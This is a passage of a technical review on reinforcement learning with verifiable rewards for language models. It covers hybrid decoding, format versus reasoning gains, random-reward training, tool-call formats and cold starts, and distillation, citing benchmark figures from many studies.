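Every hybrid reply began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", with no other help, raised its score to 13.23%, which accounts for 35% of the gain. The 35% figure is rough, since forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61% and the base model's own score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3% between runs. In 43% of hybrid replies, the base model's preferred first token was "Assistant", apparently a continuation of the chat template. Some of the benefit may therefore come from getting the model to start answering.

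The choice of word affects accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), an opening that ended in "Okay" raised a base model's accuracy from 41.5% to 76.9%, while openings with randomly chosen tokens gave between 27% and 47%. Presumably "Okay" often comes before careful reasoning in the training text.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, later replacements contributed more than the opening, adding 5.2 points to the score reached with only the opening "Alright". Simple rules did not reproduce this gain. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per reply, but accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48% when the base model was forced to write it each time it began a new section after a formula. Finding the right positions is easier than choosing the right token there. A classifier that saw only the base model's probabilities ranked a position where training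 had greatly changed the next-token distribution above an ordinary one 97–98% of the time.

The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole reply, with odds that matched the hybrid's pass@1, gave 61.45%. RLVR's useful choices can therefore be kept without the loss of coverage seen in the repeated-sampling tests. The evidence that the hybrid solves problems the base model cannot is weaker, because the 95% interval for its lead over the base model includes zero. Each hybrid attempt also takes more computation, since both models run at every step.

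### Separating format from reasoning

A model can reach the right answer and still score zero because a grader cannot find the answer. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) use three measures to separate wrong answers from formatting failures. Strict accuracy requires a correct answer inside the required wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. Lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper and, if necessary, takes the last number in the reply. The tag rate is the share of replies with a valid wrapper, whether or not the answer is correct. In one of their examples, the base model correctly calculates the answer, 7, but omits the tags, so its reply counts as correct only under lenient accuracy. The trained model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags.

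If correctness and formatting are roughly independent, then

strict accuracy ≈ lenient accuracy × tag rate

For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a short training run mostly changed the tag rate:

| Model | Strict | Lenient | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Before training, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

Du and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They fitted one dictionary to the base model and all its training checkpoints, then kept it fixed so that each feature meant the same thing at every checkpoint. The features that training strengthened mostly responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers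 around formulas. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 updates.

Du and colleagues added the strengthened features to the base model's activity without changing its weights (the steering row). This reproduced the whole rise in strict accuracy. They conclude that steering recovers around 80% of reinforcement learning's "performance gain", but most of that gain was in formatting. The three-point rise in lenient accuracy after short training is well within the margin of error.

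Longer training had a larger effect on the answers themselves. After 2,000 more updates, lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% for the base model in that comparison. The tag rate rose from 10.8% to 98.3%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 40.8%. With the new tag rate and the old lenient accuracy, strict accuracy would have been about 29.5%, so formatting explains roughly two thirds of the rise in strict accuracy. Some of the lenient gain may also come from formatting, since a model that stops right after its answer is less likely to end on an irrelevant number.

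Du and colleagues also compared the trained model with the base model under few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, the examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0% without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it from 36.0% to only 45.2%, while the trained model reached 61.4%. Worked examples therefore matched nearly all of the gain from training on the easier problems, but just over a third of it on the harder ones.

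They then took 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly with greedy decoding but correctly after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, and its average success rate was already 23.5%. This is clear amplification, but these were easy school problems on which greedy decoding happened to fail, so they provide little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

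### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO but gave each attempt a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability instead of checking its answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label added 24.1 points. Llama and OLMo models usually gained nothing from such rewards or got worse.

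Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run the code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its replies. It was correct in 60.9% of the replies with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of replies containing code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed the same for each kind of reply, this increase would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to about 59%, which is roughly half of the observed gain. Other changes, such as less repetition, may explain some of the rest.

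Forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training, but the same sentence cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. The team's web post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

Researchers still disagree about how random rewards can train a model. Random advantages average to zero, so they should favour no particular behaviour. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the rule in GRPO that stops reinforcing a token once its probability has moved too far from its old value. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 2% reaches it at 2.4%, but a token at 90% never can, because its limit would be 108%. Clipping can therefore favour what the model already tends to write. When the team removed clipping, random rewards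 no longer produced reliable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is. A third explanation is that the model had seen the test problems in training. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

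Memorised test questions can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also got such gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights. With checkpoints from early in pretraining, even correct rewards barely helped. Late in pretraining, correct rewards added 79.5 points on average to a model that started at 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3. Just after mid-training began, random rewards added 26.8 points on average, but most of that came from four of the eight runs. At other mid-training checkpoints, their average effect was as low as a loss of 11.8 points, so random rewards are a very unreliable way to train a model.

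Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% before training. After training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

Much of the research on RLVR, including most of the token-level experiments above, uses Qwen models. A new training method that adds 15 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 has improved it less than training with random rewards has, so its developers need to compare it with a random-reward run and test it on other model families and newer problems. Relying on Qwen could also make RLVR look more like pure amplification than it is. A model with extensive mathematical pretraining already has many useful behaviors for training to bring out. In model families that lack those behaviors, a larger share of any gain may depend on rewards that identify correct answers.

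## Tool-call format and the start of agent training

A maths model that leaves out its answer tags has still worked through the problem, but an agent that writes a malformed tool call gets no result and may have nothing to reason about. Many developers give agents a cold start before reinforcement learning for this reason. In most of the controlled experiments, though, the models could already write working calls, and the cold start mainly changed how often and how well they used their tools.

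### How broken calls remove the training signal

Suppose an agent has to look up five facts, with one call for each, and then combine them. It leaves out a closing brace in the second call, so the harness doesn't run the call and returns nothing. Some harnesses end the attempt there, with a reward of 0. Others let the model continue without the fact, which usually leads to a wrong answer and also a reward of 0. If the other seven attempts in the group also score 0, GRPO gets no signal and training doesn't correct the formatting error.

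If each call parses with probability v, an attempt needs n calls, and the agent succeeds with probability s when all of them parse, then

P(success) = s × vⁿ

The table uses n = 5 and s = 0.2. A group carries a signal if it contains both a success and a failure.

| Calls that parse | Attempts in which all five parse | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 8 with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 20% | 83% |
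| 95% | 77% | 15.5% | 74% |
| 80% | 33% | 6.6% | 42% |
| 60% | 8% | 1.6% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

When 95% of calls are valid, the errors have little effect. At 30%, only about one group in 260 provides a training signal, so the developer has to sample roughly 2,000 attempts for each useful group. Longer tasks require a higher rate of valid calls. With 30 calls per attempt, only 21% of attempts would have no invalid calls at a 95% rate, and the agent would need a rate of about 99% to do as well as it did at 95% with five calls.

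The calculation assumes that calls fail independently and that one broken call ruins the attempt. Real errors probably cluster, because a model tends to repeat the format it used earlier in the conversation. In the extreme case, 30% of attempts contain only valid calls and the rest contain no valid calls. The average rate of valid calls is still 30%, but 6% of attempts succeed and 39% of groups carry a signal. The share of complete attempts in which every necessary call runs is therefore a better guide than the average rate of valid calls.

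### When training teaches a model to avoid tools

The agent in this example could succeed only by using its tools. If it can sometimes recall or guess the answer, the groups may carry a signal that favours direct answers. Barzilai and colleagues' ratio gives a rough idea of when this happens. For the choice to use tools, it is

ρ = P(success, if the model uses tools) / P(success, if it answers directly)

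Suppose direct answers are correct 5% of the time. If 95% of calls are valid, ρ is about 3.1, so training makes tool use more likely. If only 30% are valid, ρ is about 0.01, so training makes tool use less likely, even though tools would help a model that could call them reliably. The break-even point is (0.05/0.2)^(1/5), or about 76% valid calls. If direct answers are correct 15% of the time, the break-even point rises to 94%. A model may therefore need to make valid calls very reliably before it learns to use tools on questions it can often answer directly.

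In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw tool use collapse in this way. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images and video as well as text, to answer questions about long videos. The model sees an overview of up to 64 frames and can call a tool that crops out a stretch of the video for closer inspection. After a cold start, it averaged 2.50 calls per training attempt, but ordinary GRPO brought this close to zero within seven steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to two things: many calls were malformed, and the overview frames were often enough to answer the question, so attempts without the tool could earn just as much reward.

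To make the tool matter more, they varied the number of overview frames at random from 4 to 64. With only this change, the model kept making 1.36 calls per attempt but was less accurate than the model trained with ordinary GRPO on four of six evaluations, so the extra calls did not reliably help. Their full method also rewarded tool calls and properly closed tags. The model trained with it averaged 0.21 calls per training attempt and was the most accurate on all six evaluations. Without the reward for tool calls, the average fell to 0.04 calls.

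These counts depend heavily on the sampling temperature. With greedy decoding, the final model called the tool on nearly every test question. At the training temperature of 0.7, only 47.4% of the cold-started model's attempts contained a complete, parseable call, and after nine steps of ordinary GRPO, 18.2% did. Both samples were small (166 and 56 attempts). A developer who checks the format with greedy decoding could badly overestimate how many calls will parse during training.

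### What a working call requires

Tool calling includes at least four abilities: knowing the syntax, choosing to make a call, filling in the arguments correctly and using the result. A cold start can improve any of them, so a gain from a cold start does not show that the model lacked the syntax.

Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Customer-Agent*, measured some of these abilities separately. Their agent answers questions about long simulated shopping histories. Each history sits in a file, and the agent has to run code, such as a database query, to read it. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B on histories of up to 32,000 tokens:

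| Stage | Attempts a call | At least one call runs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86% | 79% | 13.8% |
| After a cold start | 79% | 77% | 36.4% |
| After a cold start and RLVR | 95% | 69% | 62.5% |

The untrained model usually made a tool call and usually got at least one to run, but it rarely answered correctly. With the whole history in its prompt and no tool, it scored 48.0%. During training, the share of questions with a working call fell by ten percentage points while accuracy more than quadrupled, so most of the improvement must have come from writing better queries and using the results better. Qwen3-1.7B had more trouble getting calls to run. It got at least one to run on 42% of questions before training and 79% afterwards.

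A model can also score well on format without ever using a tool. When Yang and colleagues trained the older Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the same settings as Qwen3-VL-8B, its formatting stayed nearly perfect, but it made no tool calls in 520 steps. They suggest that pretraining and earlier tuning had given it a weaker tendency to use tools, although the two models differ in other ways. A format check that accepts answers without tool calls could not have detected the lack of tool use.

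Mistakes in a tool call's arguments are harder to spot than broken syntax because the call still runs. A poorly worded search returns real web pages, and a query on the wrong column returns a real number. The model has to notice that the result does not answer the question.

### Experiments with and without a cold start

*ASTER* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared five starting points for reinforcement learning, using Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, competition maths problems and a tool that runs code. Two runs had no cold start. One of these rewarded any correct answer, and the other rewarded a correct answer only if the attempt had used the tool. The remaining three runs each began with a different set of example trajectories.

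Without a cold start or a tool requirement, the model gradually came to use the tool very little. Requiring a call increased tool use at first, but the model often went back to using code just to check its reasoning briefly. Two of the cold-start datasets consisted mostly of trajectories with one or two calls, and neither led to better results than the run with no cold start. The third had many more trajectories with long series of calls. After training on it, the model kept using the tool heavily and was the most accurate of the five.

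The run that required a call suggests that this Qwen model could already write working calls but lacked the habit of planning a solution around them. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting their 45,000 examples by number of calls and repeating the same reinforcement learning. The best results came from only 4,000 trajectories with at least nine calls each. The full set came second, followed by 37,000 with at most five calls and 22,000 with at most one. Most of these sets contained plenty of examples of the syntax, so a shortage of format training can't explain the ranking.

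A good cold start can make the model worse at first. The starting model scored 72.7% on AIME 2025 without tools. The cold-started version scored 54.6%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to 85.0%. A developer who chose a cold start by its immediate accuracy might have rejected the one that worked best.

Web search gives a similar picture. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, trained Qwen3-14B to answer hard research questions with a search tool and a page-reading tool. They ran reinforcement learning both with and without a cold start:

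| Benchmark | Starting model | Reinforcement learning only | Cold start only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1.0% | 3.0% | 4.7% | 10.0% |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 10.4% | 15.8% | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Xbench-DS | 20.0% | 33.3% | 28.0% | 35.3% |

The second and last columns of scores form the controlled comparison. The other two columns come from the paper's main results, where the finished agent scored higher than in this comparison (15.3% on BrowseComp), so the settings may not match exactly. Adding the cold start to reinforcement learning raised the Xbench-DS score by only two points but more than tripled the score on BrowseComp, where questions need much longer searches.

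The agent trained without a cold start had no serious trouble with the tool-call format, since it averaged 9.7 calls per question on BrowseComp. The agent with a cold start averaged 33.5 calls and learned to try different queries, while the other agent more often repeated the same one. The 14,000 example trajectories used for the cold start came from o3, a much stronger OpenAI model, so they taught a search strategy as well as the syntax.

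This comparison may also exaggerate the value of the cold start. Zhang and colleagues chose the reinforcement learning questions by testing the cold-started model and keeping those it solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. If the run without a cold start used the same questions, many were probably too hard for its model. It would then have produced fewer groups of attempts with differing rewards, which GRPO needs in order to learn, even if all its calls had parsed.

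The clearest case of tool use growing without a cold start is *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3 models to search the web and read pages. An attempt ended, with a penalty, as soon as a call broke the required JSON format. Reinforcement learning still increased the average number of calls, whether it started from the original model or followed an ordinary cold start. Both resulting agents searched less deeply and scored lower than one whose cold start used trajectories built from random plans of three to eight tool calls.

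The plans alone were not enough to produce those trajectories. Qwen3-32B, which wrote them, averaged 1.40 calls with an ordinary prompt and 2.05 with a plan added. When Zeng and colleagues also began each of its thoughts with a cue, such as a suggestion to examine one of the pages, the average rose to 4.36. Removing the cues from the training data lowered the trained agent's score on WebWalkerQA, a web-navigation benchmark, from 0.474 to 0.411. But it raised the agent's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 0.475 to 0.511, so deeper searching doesn't help on every task.

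### Cases where the format itself was unfamiliar

ParaVT comes closer to testing whether a missing format prevents learning. Yang and colleagues wanted Qwen3-VL-8B to request several video crops in one turn. The model had already learned a tool-call schema, but its developers had not trained it to do this. Yang and colleagues write that exploratory runs without a cold start failed to produce parseable attempts, but they give no success rates for those runs.

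With their modified version of GRPO, however, skipping the cold start lowered scores by at most 1.8 points on any of the six evaluations in their ablation table (58.6% against 60.4% on LongVideoBench) and made no difference on one. Without the cold start, the average gain over the starting model was 89% of the full method's. The modified training rewards properly closed tags, which might explain why it succeeded where the exploratory runs failed. Alternatively, the model may have improved at answering from the overview frames and hardly used the tool. Yang and colleagues report neither format scores nor call counts for this run, so we know that accuracy can improve without the cold start, but not whether tool use can.

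In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to split problems into parts and pass them to tools and other models, with up to four calls at a time. They report that without a cold start, most early attempts ended in parsing or execution errors, rewards were rare, and the model fell back on answering in a single turn. Their evidence, a graph of the average number of turns during training, supports the claim that tool use collapsed, but they report neither that run's accuracy nor the share of calls that failed to parse.

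The reward Yuan and colleagues used may also explain the collapse. It had separate terms for correctness, format, varied use of tools, and efficiency. A short direct answer earns the full efficiency reward and may earn the format reward too. The untrained model could also make at least some working calls, since the paper shows how it divided them among the available tools and models. Parsing errors may have started the collapse, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of rewarding short direct answers.

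Other reports of failure are even weaker evidence. In *Glance, Scrutinize, and Think*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) say that reinforcement learning applied directly to Qwen2.5-VL-7B collapsed in preliminary experiments on finding unusual events in videos. The model almost never called the cropping tool, and when it did, it could not interpret the extra frames. Perfect syntax would not have fixed that second problem. Their results table has no run without a cold start. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that their shopping agent needed a cold start to avoid frequent syntax errors, but they did not train an agent without one.

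### Ways to supply a missing format

The usual remedy is a cold start on example calls, and a small set can be enough. Liu and colleagues used 762 trajectories, which raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of questions with at least one working call from 42% to 57%. RLVR then raised it to 79%. Reinforcement learning therefore fixed more of the execution errors than the examples did, although it might not have done so without them.

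More examples are not always better. When Yang and colleagues added parallel calls to their cold-start data, the resulting model was more accurate before reinforcement learning but made no tool calls during it. One explanation they suggest is that the stronger model could answer too many of the questions directly.

Another remedy is partial credit for calls that run. In Liu and colleagues' reward, a correct answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns −1 plus 0.1 for each turn with a working call, up to a limit. A wrong answer with three such turns earns −0.7 and one with none earns −1, so the update favours the attempt whose code ran. But this credit could also train the model to make pointless calls, so Gao and colleagues left out an explicit bonus. They instead based part of the reward on how well the last cropped window matched the event, so a model can't earn that part without calling the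 tool.

Finer scoring can also help a model whose calls parse but contain mistakes. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) scores the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values separately. In the Paris weather example, suppose the model picks the right tool and city but leaves out the unit. The tool name and the one value it supplied each score 1. The argument names score 0.67 on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and extra items. With equal weights, the call earns 0.89, while a call to the wrong tool would earn much less. This scoring requires a known correct call for comparison, which many long tasks don't have.

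Rewarding format alone may not work. Yang and colleagues first trained on only the format reward, planning to add the accuracy reward later. After 160 steps, the format score was still at its starting value of 0.13.

Constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the schema, could in principle raise the 30% in the five-call example to nearly 100%. The success rate would then rise from 0.05% to at most 20%, and probably less, because the calls that needed correcting may also have worse arguments. The constraint takes effect only once the model has begun a call, so it doesn't help when the model answers without calling a tool. The training software also has to account for the constraint, or the update will treat forced tokens as though the model had chosen them freely.

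Yang and colleagues fixed only the tokens that open the model's reasoning. After nine steps with this constraint and no reward for closing tags, 9.5% of attempts contained a parseable call, compared with 18.2% under ordinary GRPO. Each sample had only 56 attempts, so the difference may be noise, but there is no sign that fixing the opening helped. This result provides little evidence about constraining the call itself.

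A tolerant parser changes the software instead of the model. Acikgoz and colleagues convert common variants of a tool call into one standard form before scoring them. A parser like this might have rescued most of the *AGIBenchmark* episodes that ended without a recognised call. But training then no longer discourages the variants, so the agent may fail if deployed with a stricter parser.

The harness can also report failed calls so the model can try again. Yuan and colleagues' software checks each call separately, runs the valid ones and returns a parsing error for the rest. In the five-call example at 30% valid calls, suppose the model can retry each call up to three times, with the same 30% chance on each try. It then eventually makes a valid call 76% of the time, about 5% of attempts succeed, and 34% of groups carry a signal, up from 0.4%. The gain depends on whether the error message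 shows what to fix, because a model that gets the format wrong may repeat the same mistake every time.

### Is native tool calling necessary?

The most direct test of whether self-improvement requires native tool calling would be to train the same starting model twice, once with its native format and once with a format described only in the prompt. None of these experiments did this, so the evidence is indirect, but it counts against native tool calling being strictly required.

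The nearest comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, who wanted to understand why their model kept switching formats. Qwen3-VL's native tool-call tag is a single token in its vocabulary. They repeated the cold start with a different tag that takes several tokens to write. During reinforcement learning, the retrained model wrote the new tag in only 1.8% of attempts and the native tag in 5.4%, although the new examples never used the native one. In total, 7.2% of attempts contained either tag, half the 14.4% for the model trained on its native tag. A native format therefore seems easier to maintain during training, but the model trained on the native tag was also unreliable and sometimes switched to the other one.

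Liu and colleagues' shopping agent puts its code between a pair of tags instead of using Qwen3's native JSON format. The untrained models presumably had to learn the tag format from the prompt. Qwen3-4B still got at least one call to run on 79% of questions, which would be more than enough for training to begin if the model also knew how to use the results.

Native support for tool calling is not sufficient either. The ASTER, InfoAgent and orchestrator experiments all started from Qwen3 models that had this support, but without a cold start, the models used tools too little or used them poorly. In at least the first two cases, the models lacked the ability to use tools in a sustained and purposeful way, and training on correctly formatted single calls would not have taught them this.

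Tool-R0 teaches models to call tools through self-play, without any human-written tasks, but it depends on a model that sometimes makes correct calls from the start. Acikgoz and colleagues report a relative improvement of 92.5%, which means that the starting model already achieved about 52% of the final score. Their training also gives no difficulty reward to a practice task if none of the model's sampled calls matches the expected one.

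The capability floor for this kind of training, the level of ability below which it yields little or no gain, is thus better stated as a rate of executable attempts than as a particular format. Enough complete attempts must run at the training temperature for some to succeed, and attempts with tools must succeed more often than direct answers. Native tool calling, a short cold start, a clear prompt and an error-tolerant harness all make this easier to achieve. The necessary rate rises with the number of calls and with the model's ability to answer without tools, so no single threshold applies everywhere.

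A developer can measure most of this before training. Yang and colleagues recommend sampling the model at the training temperature and recording its format score and how often it calls tools. It would also help to record the model's success rate on attempts where every call runs, and its success rate without tools. If most calls fail to parse, a few hundred examples or a better parser may be enough. If the calls run but the answers are still wrong, as with the untrained shopping agent, the model needs to learn which calls to make and how to use the results.

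## Distillation into models that lack the prerequisites

If a model fails nearly every attempt, its developer can get the missing steps from a teacher instead of waiting for a lucky success. Some of the cold starts in the last section did this with trajectories from a much stronger model. The student may still need some minimum ability before it can learn from them.

A stronger teacher gives the student information from outside the model. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt, so any outside information has to come from that text. A solution written by a person provides it, but in a summary of the model's own past attempts, the only outside information is how the environment responded to them.

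### Imitation and correction

The simplest method trains the student to reproduce whole trajectories. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, minimise

L = −Σₜ log p(rₜ, aₜ | x, τ₍<t₎)

where x is the task, rₜ and aₜ are the teacher's thought and action at step t, and τ₍<t₎ is everything before that step. The student reads the tool results but does not train to predict them. If it gives the teacher's next token a probability of 1%, that token adds 4.6 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for a token at 90%. The least likely steps therefore get the strongest push, and the student never has to sample them first.

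Imitation only covers situations that the teacher reached. A student that makes an early mistake may find itself somewhere no example shows, and its errors can then accumulate. On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the attempt. At each token, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own next-token probabilities q, which the student's probabilities p should match:

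L = Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ), where KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)]

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10% while the student gives them 50% each, the divergence is 0.37, and it falls to zero when they agree. (Some versions swap q and p.)

### Reasoning that small students learn badly

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 competition problems. In one comparison, the solutions were either long, with a lot of self-correction, or short. In the other, they came from a teacher with either 72 billion or 3 billion weights. The table gives average scores on five maths benchmarks for the Qwen2.5 students:

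| Student | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

In both model families, every student with 3 billion weights or fewer had a lower average score after training on long reasoning than on short reasoning, and every larger student had a higher one. Li and colleagues call this the learnability gap. It only compares the two kinds of training text, so the smaller students may still have learned something from the long solutions. The averages are also noisy because they give AIME 2024, which has 30 problems with one attempt at each, the same weight as much larger benchmarks. For the 3B student, two AIME problems account for 1.3 of the 3.1 points between short and long reasoning.

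That student's "small teacher" was the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Training the student on its own filtered solutions helped about as much as training it on those from a model 24 times its size.

Size is probably only part of the explanation. The gap for long reasoning was much smaller for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which has the same number of weights as the general 1.5B student but more training in mathematics. Pretrained-only students generally had a larger gap than instruction-tuned ones. The 3B student could also learn from some long solutions. When Li and colleagues trained it on one part long reasoning and four parts short, it scored 45.9, higher than with either alone. ProRL's 1.5-billion-weight starting model had also learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1.

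A student model can seem to have learned more than it has. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that models trained on ChatGPT's answers did well with human raters because they copied its fluent, confident style, while their factual accuracy stayed weak. Imitation training aimed at one set of factual questions worked much better, closing much of the gap to ChatGPT on those questions.

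Later work makes style and ability harder to separate. Li and colleagues found that distillation mostly shifted tokens such as "wait" and "But", which they class as speaking style. In the token-level experiments, however, a single "Wait" could start a check that the base model knew how to perform but had not begun. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation from DeepSeek-R1 raised pass@k at every k they tested. A student model may well gain reasoning ability by copying a careful solver's habits, but it won't learn missing facts by copying the tone of a well-informed answer.

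### Small students with tools

Kang and colleagues' agents could look facts up. The teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, solved 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 maths problems by writing Python code and searching Wikipedia, and the students trained on its correct trajectories. The tests covered eight tasks, four factual and four mathematical. The table gives average scores:

| Student | Agent prompt, no training | Trained on reasoning text | Trained on agent trajectories | With both additions |
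|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.8 | 13.6 | 19.2 | 21.9 |
| 1.5B | 7.9 | 21.2 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 3B | 21.2 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| 7B | 36.5 | 33.5 | 39.9 | 42.6 |

One addition starts the teacher's first thought with the opening of its ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other has the student write eight candidate actions at each step, discards those whose code fails, and takes a majority vote on the results. With both additions, each student from 0.5B to 3B parameters matched or beat the next larger model trained only on reasoning text.

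This is good evidence against a fixed minimum size for learning to use tools. Before training, every student except the 7B model often wrote incorrect or unparseable code, but training on fewer than 3,000 trajectories made even the smallest a working agent. However, all the students were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show that a pretrained-only model of the same size could learn as much.

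The next size up is also a weaker baseline than it sounds, because training on reasoning text barely helped these students and lowered the 3B model's average from 29.2 to 27.7. The eight candidates per step take extra computation. Without the two additions, the 0.5B agent scored 19.2, below the 1.5B model's 21.2. Much of the gain came from facts that the tools supplied. On MATH-500, where there is little to look up, the 3B student scored 54.0 after agent training and 61.8 after training on reasoning text.

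### A teacher with a hint

Self-distillation uses the on-policy loss above, but the teacher's probabilities come from the same model with a hint c in its prompt:

pₜ = π(· | x, y₍<t₎) and qₜ = π(· | x, c, y₍<t₎)

Here y₍<t₎ is what the student has written so far. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced this method for mathematics, with a correct solution as the hint. Its premise is that a capable enough model can make sense of a given solution and use it to teach the version of itself that doesn't see the solution.

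If the model can't use the hint, it gives every token the same probability with and without it, so the divergence is zero and training has nothing to change. Suppose a program crashes because it divides by zero, and the model had given the faulty token a probability of 60%. After reading the error message, a model that understands it might lower this to 10%. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) defines the token's advantage as the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Here that is log(0.1/0.6), or about −1.8, so training makes the token less likely. A model that doesn't connect the message to the mistake stays at 60%, and the advantage is log 1 = 0.

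*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a simplified model in which the teacher's initial advantage over the student depends on a context strength κ between 0 and 1. The teacher starts as a mixture, q₀ = (1 − κ)p₀ + κr, where p₀ is the untrained student and r is the desired behaviour. When κ is 0, the teacher has no initial advantage. If the student picks the right token 1% of the time and κ is 0.5, the teacher picks it about half the time.

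A developer can estimate the advantage before training by testing the model with and without the hint. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) did this for single tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct chose the correct call for 42% of requests on its own and for 100% when its prompt included an expert's response to the same request. Its reasoning was also sound in all 50 cases the researchers read, which suggests that it wasn't just copying the expert.

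Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, cut off failed maths attempts partway and had the model continue with or without a hint. Qwen3-1.7B reached the correct answer 37% of the time with no hint, 61% with only the final answer, 77% with a full solution and 32% with the solution to an unrelated problem. So even this small model could benefit from a relevant hint. Qwen3-4B gained less from the full solution, rising from 50% to 67%, mainly because it recovered more often without a hint.

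Two studies disagree about how model size affects the gains from self-distillation. Hossain and colleagues found that the average gain from standard self-distillation shrank from 3.05 points at 1.7B parameters to 0.14 at 8B, while Hübotter and colleagues report that their gains grow with size. The kind of information the model receives may explain the difference. A solution to a maths problem is easy to use, but stronger models need it less. An error message is harder to use, but even a strong model may need it because it describes a mistake the model has just made. The studies also differ in tasks and training methods, so this is only a plausible explanation.

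### What the student cannot copy

A teacher with a hint can make predictions that the student cannot reproduce without it. Suppose an agent has to find a mug that is equally likely to be in any of four drawers. A teacher that has seen the whole attempt predicts the third drawer. The student lacks that hint, and Hossain and colleagues prove that it can do no better than match the average of the teacher's predictions over all the hints that fit what it sees. In this example, the average is 25% for each drawer, which leaves a loss of log 4 (about 1.39) that training cannot remove. If mugs were usually in the top drawer, the average would be useful because it would teach the student to favor that drawer.

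The limit takes a different form in mathematics, because the problem itself determines the answer. A student could reduce the training loss by memorising each solution, but that wouldn't help it solve new problems. Hossain and colleagues therefore train on attempts that reached the correct answer, where the student needs little help. The hint they give the teacher is usually one of the student's failed attempts. This version gained between 3.2 and 3.8 points at all three model sizes, and it needs no outside information except the final answers.

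### Agents that learn from hindsight

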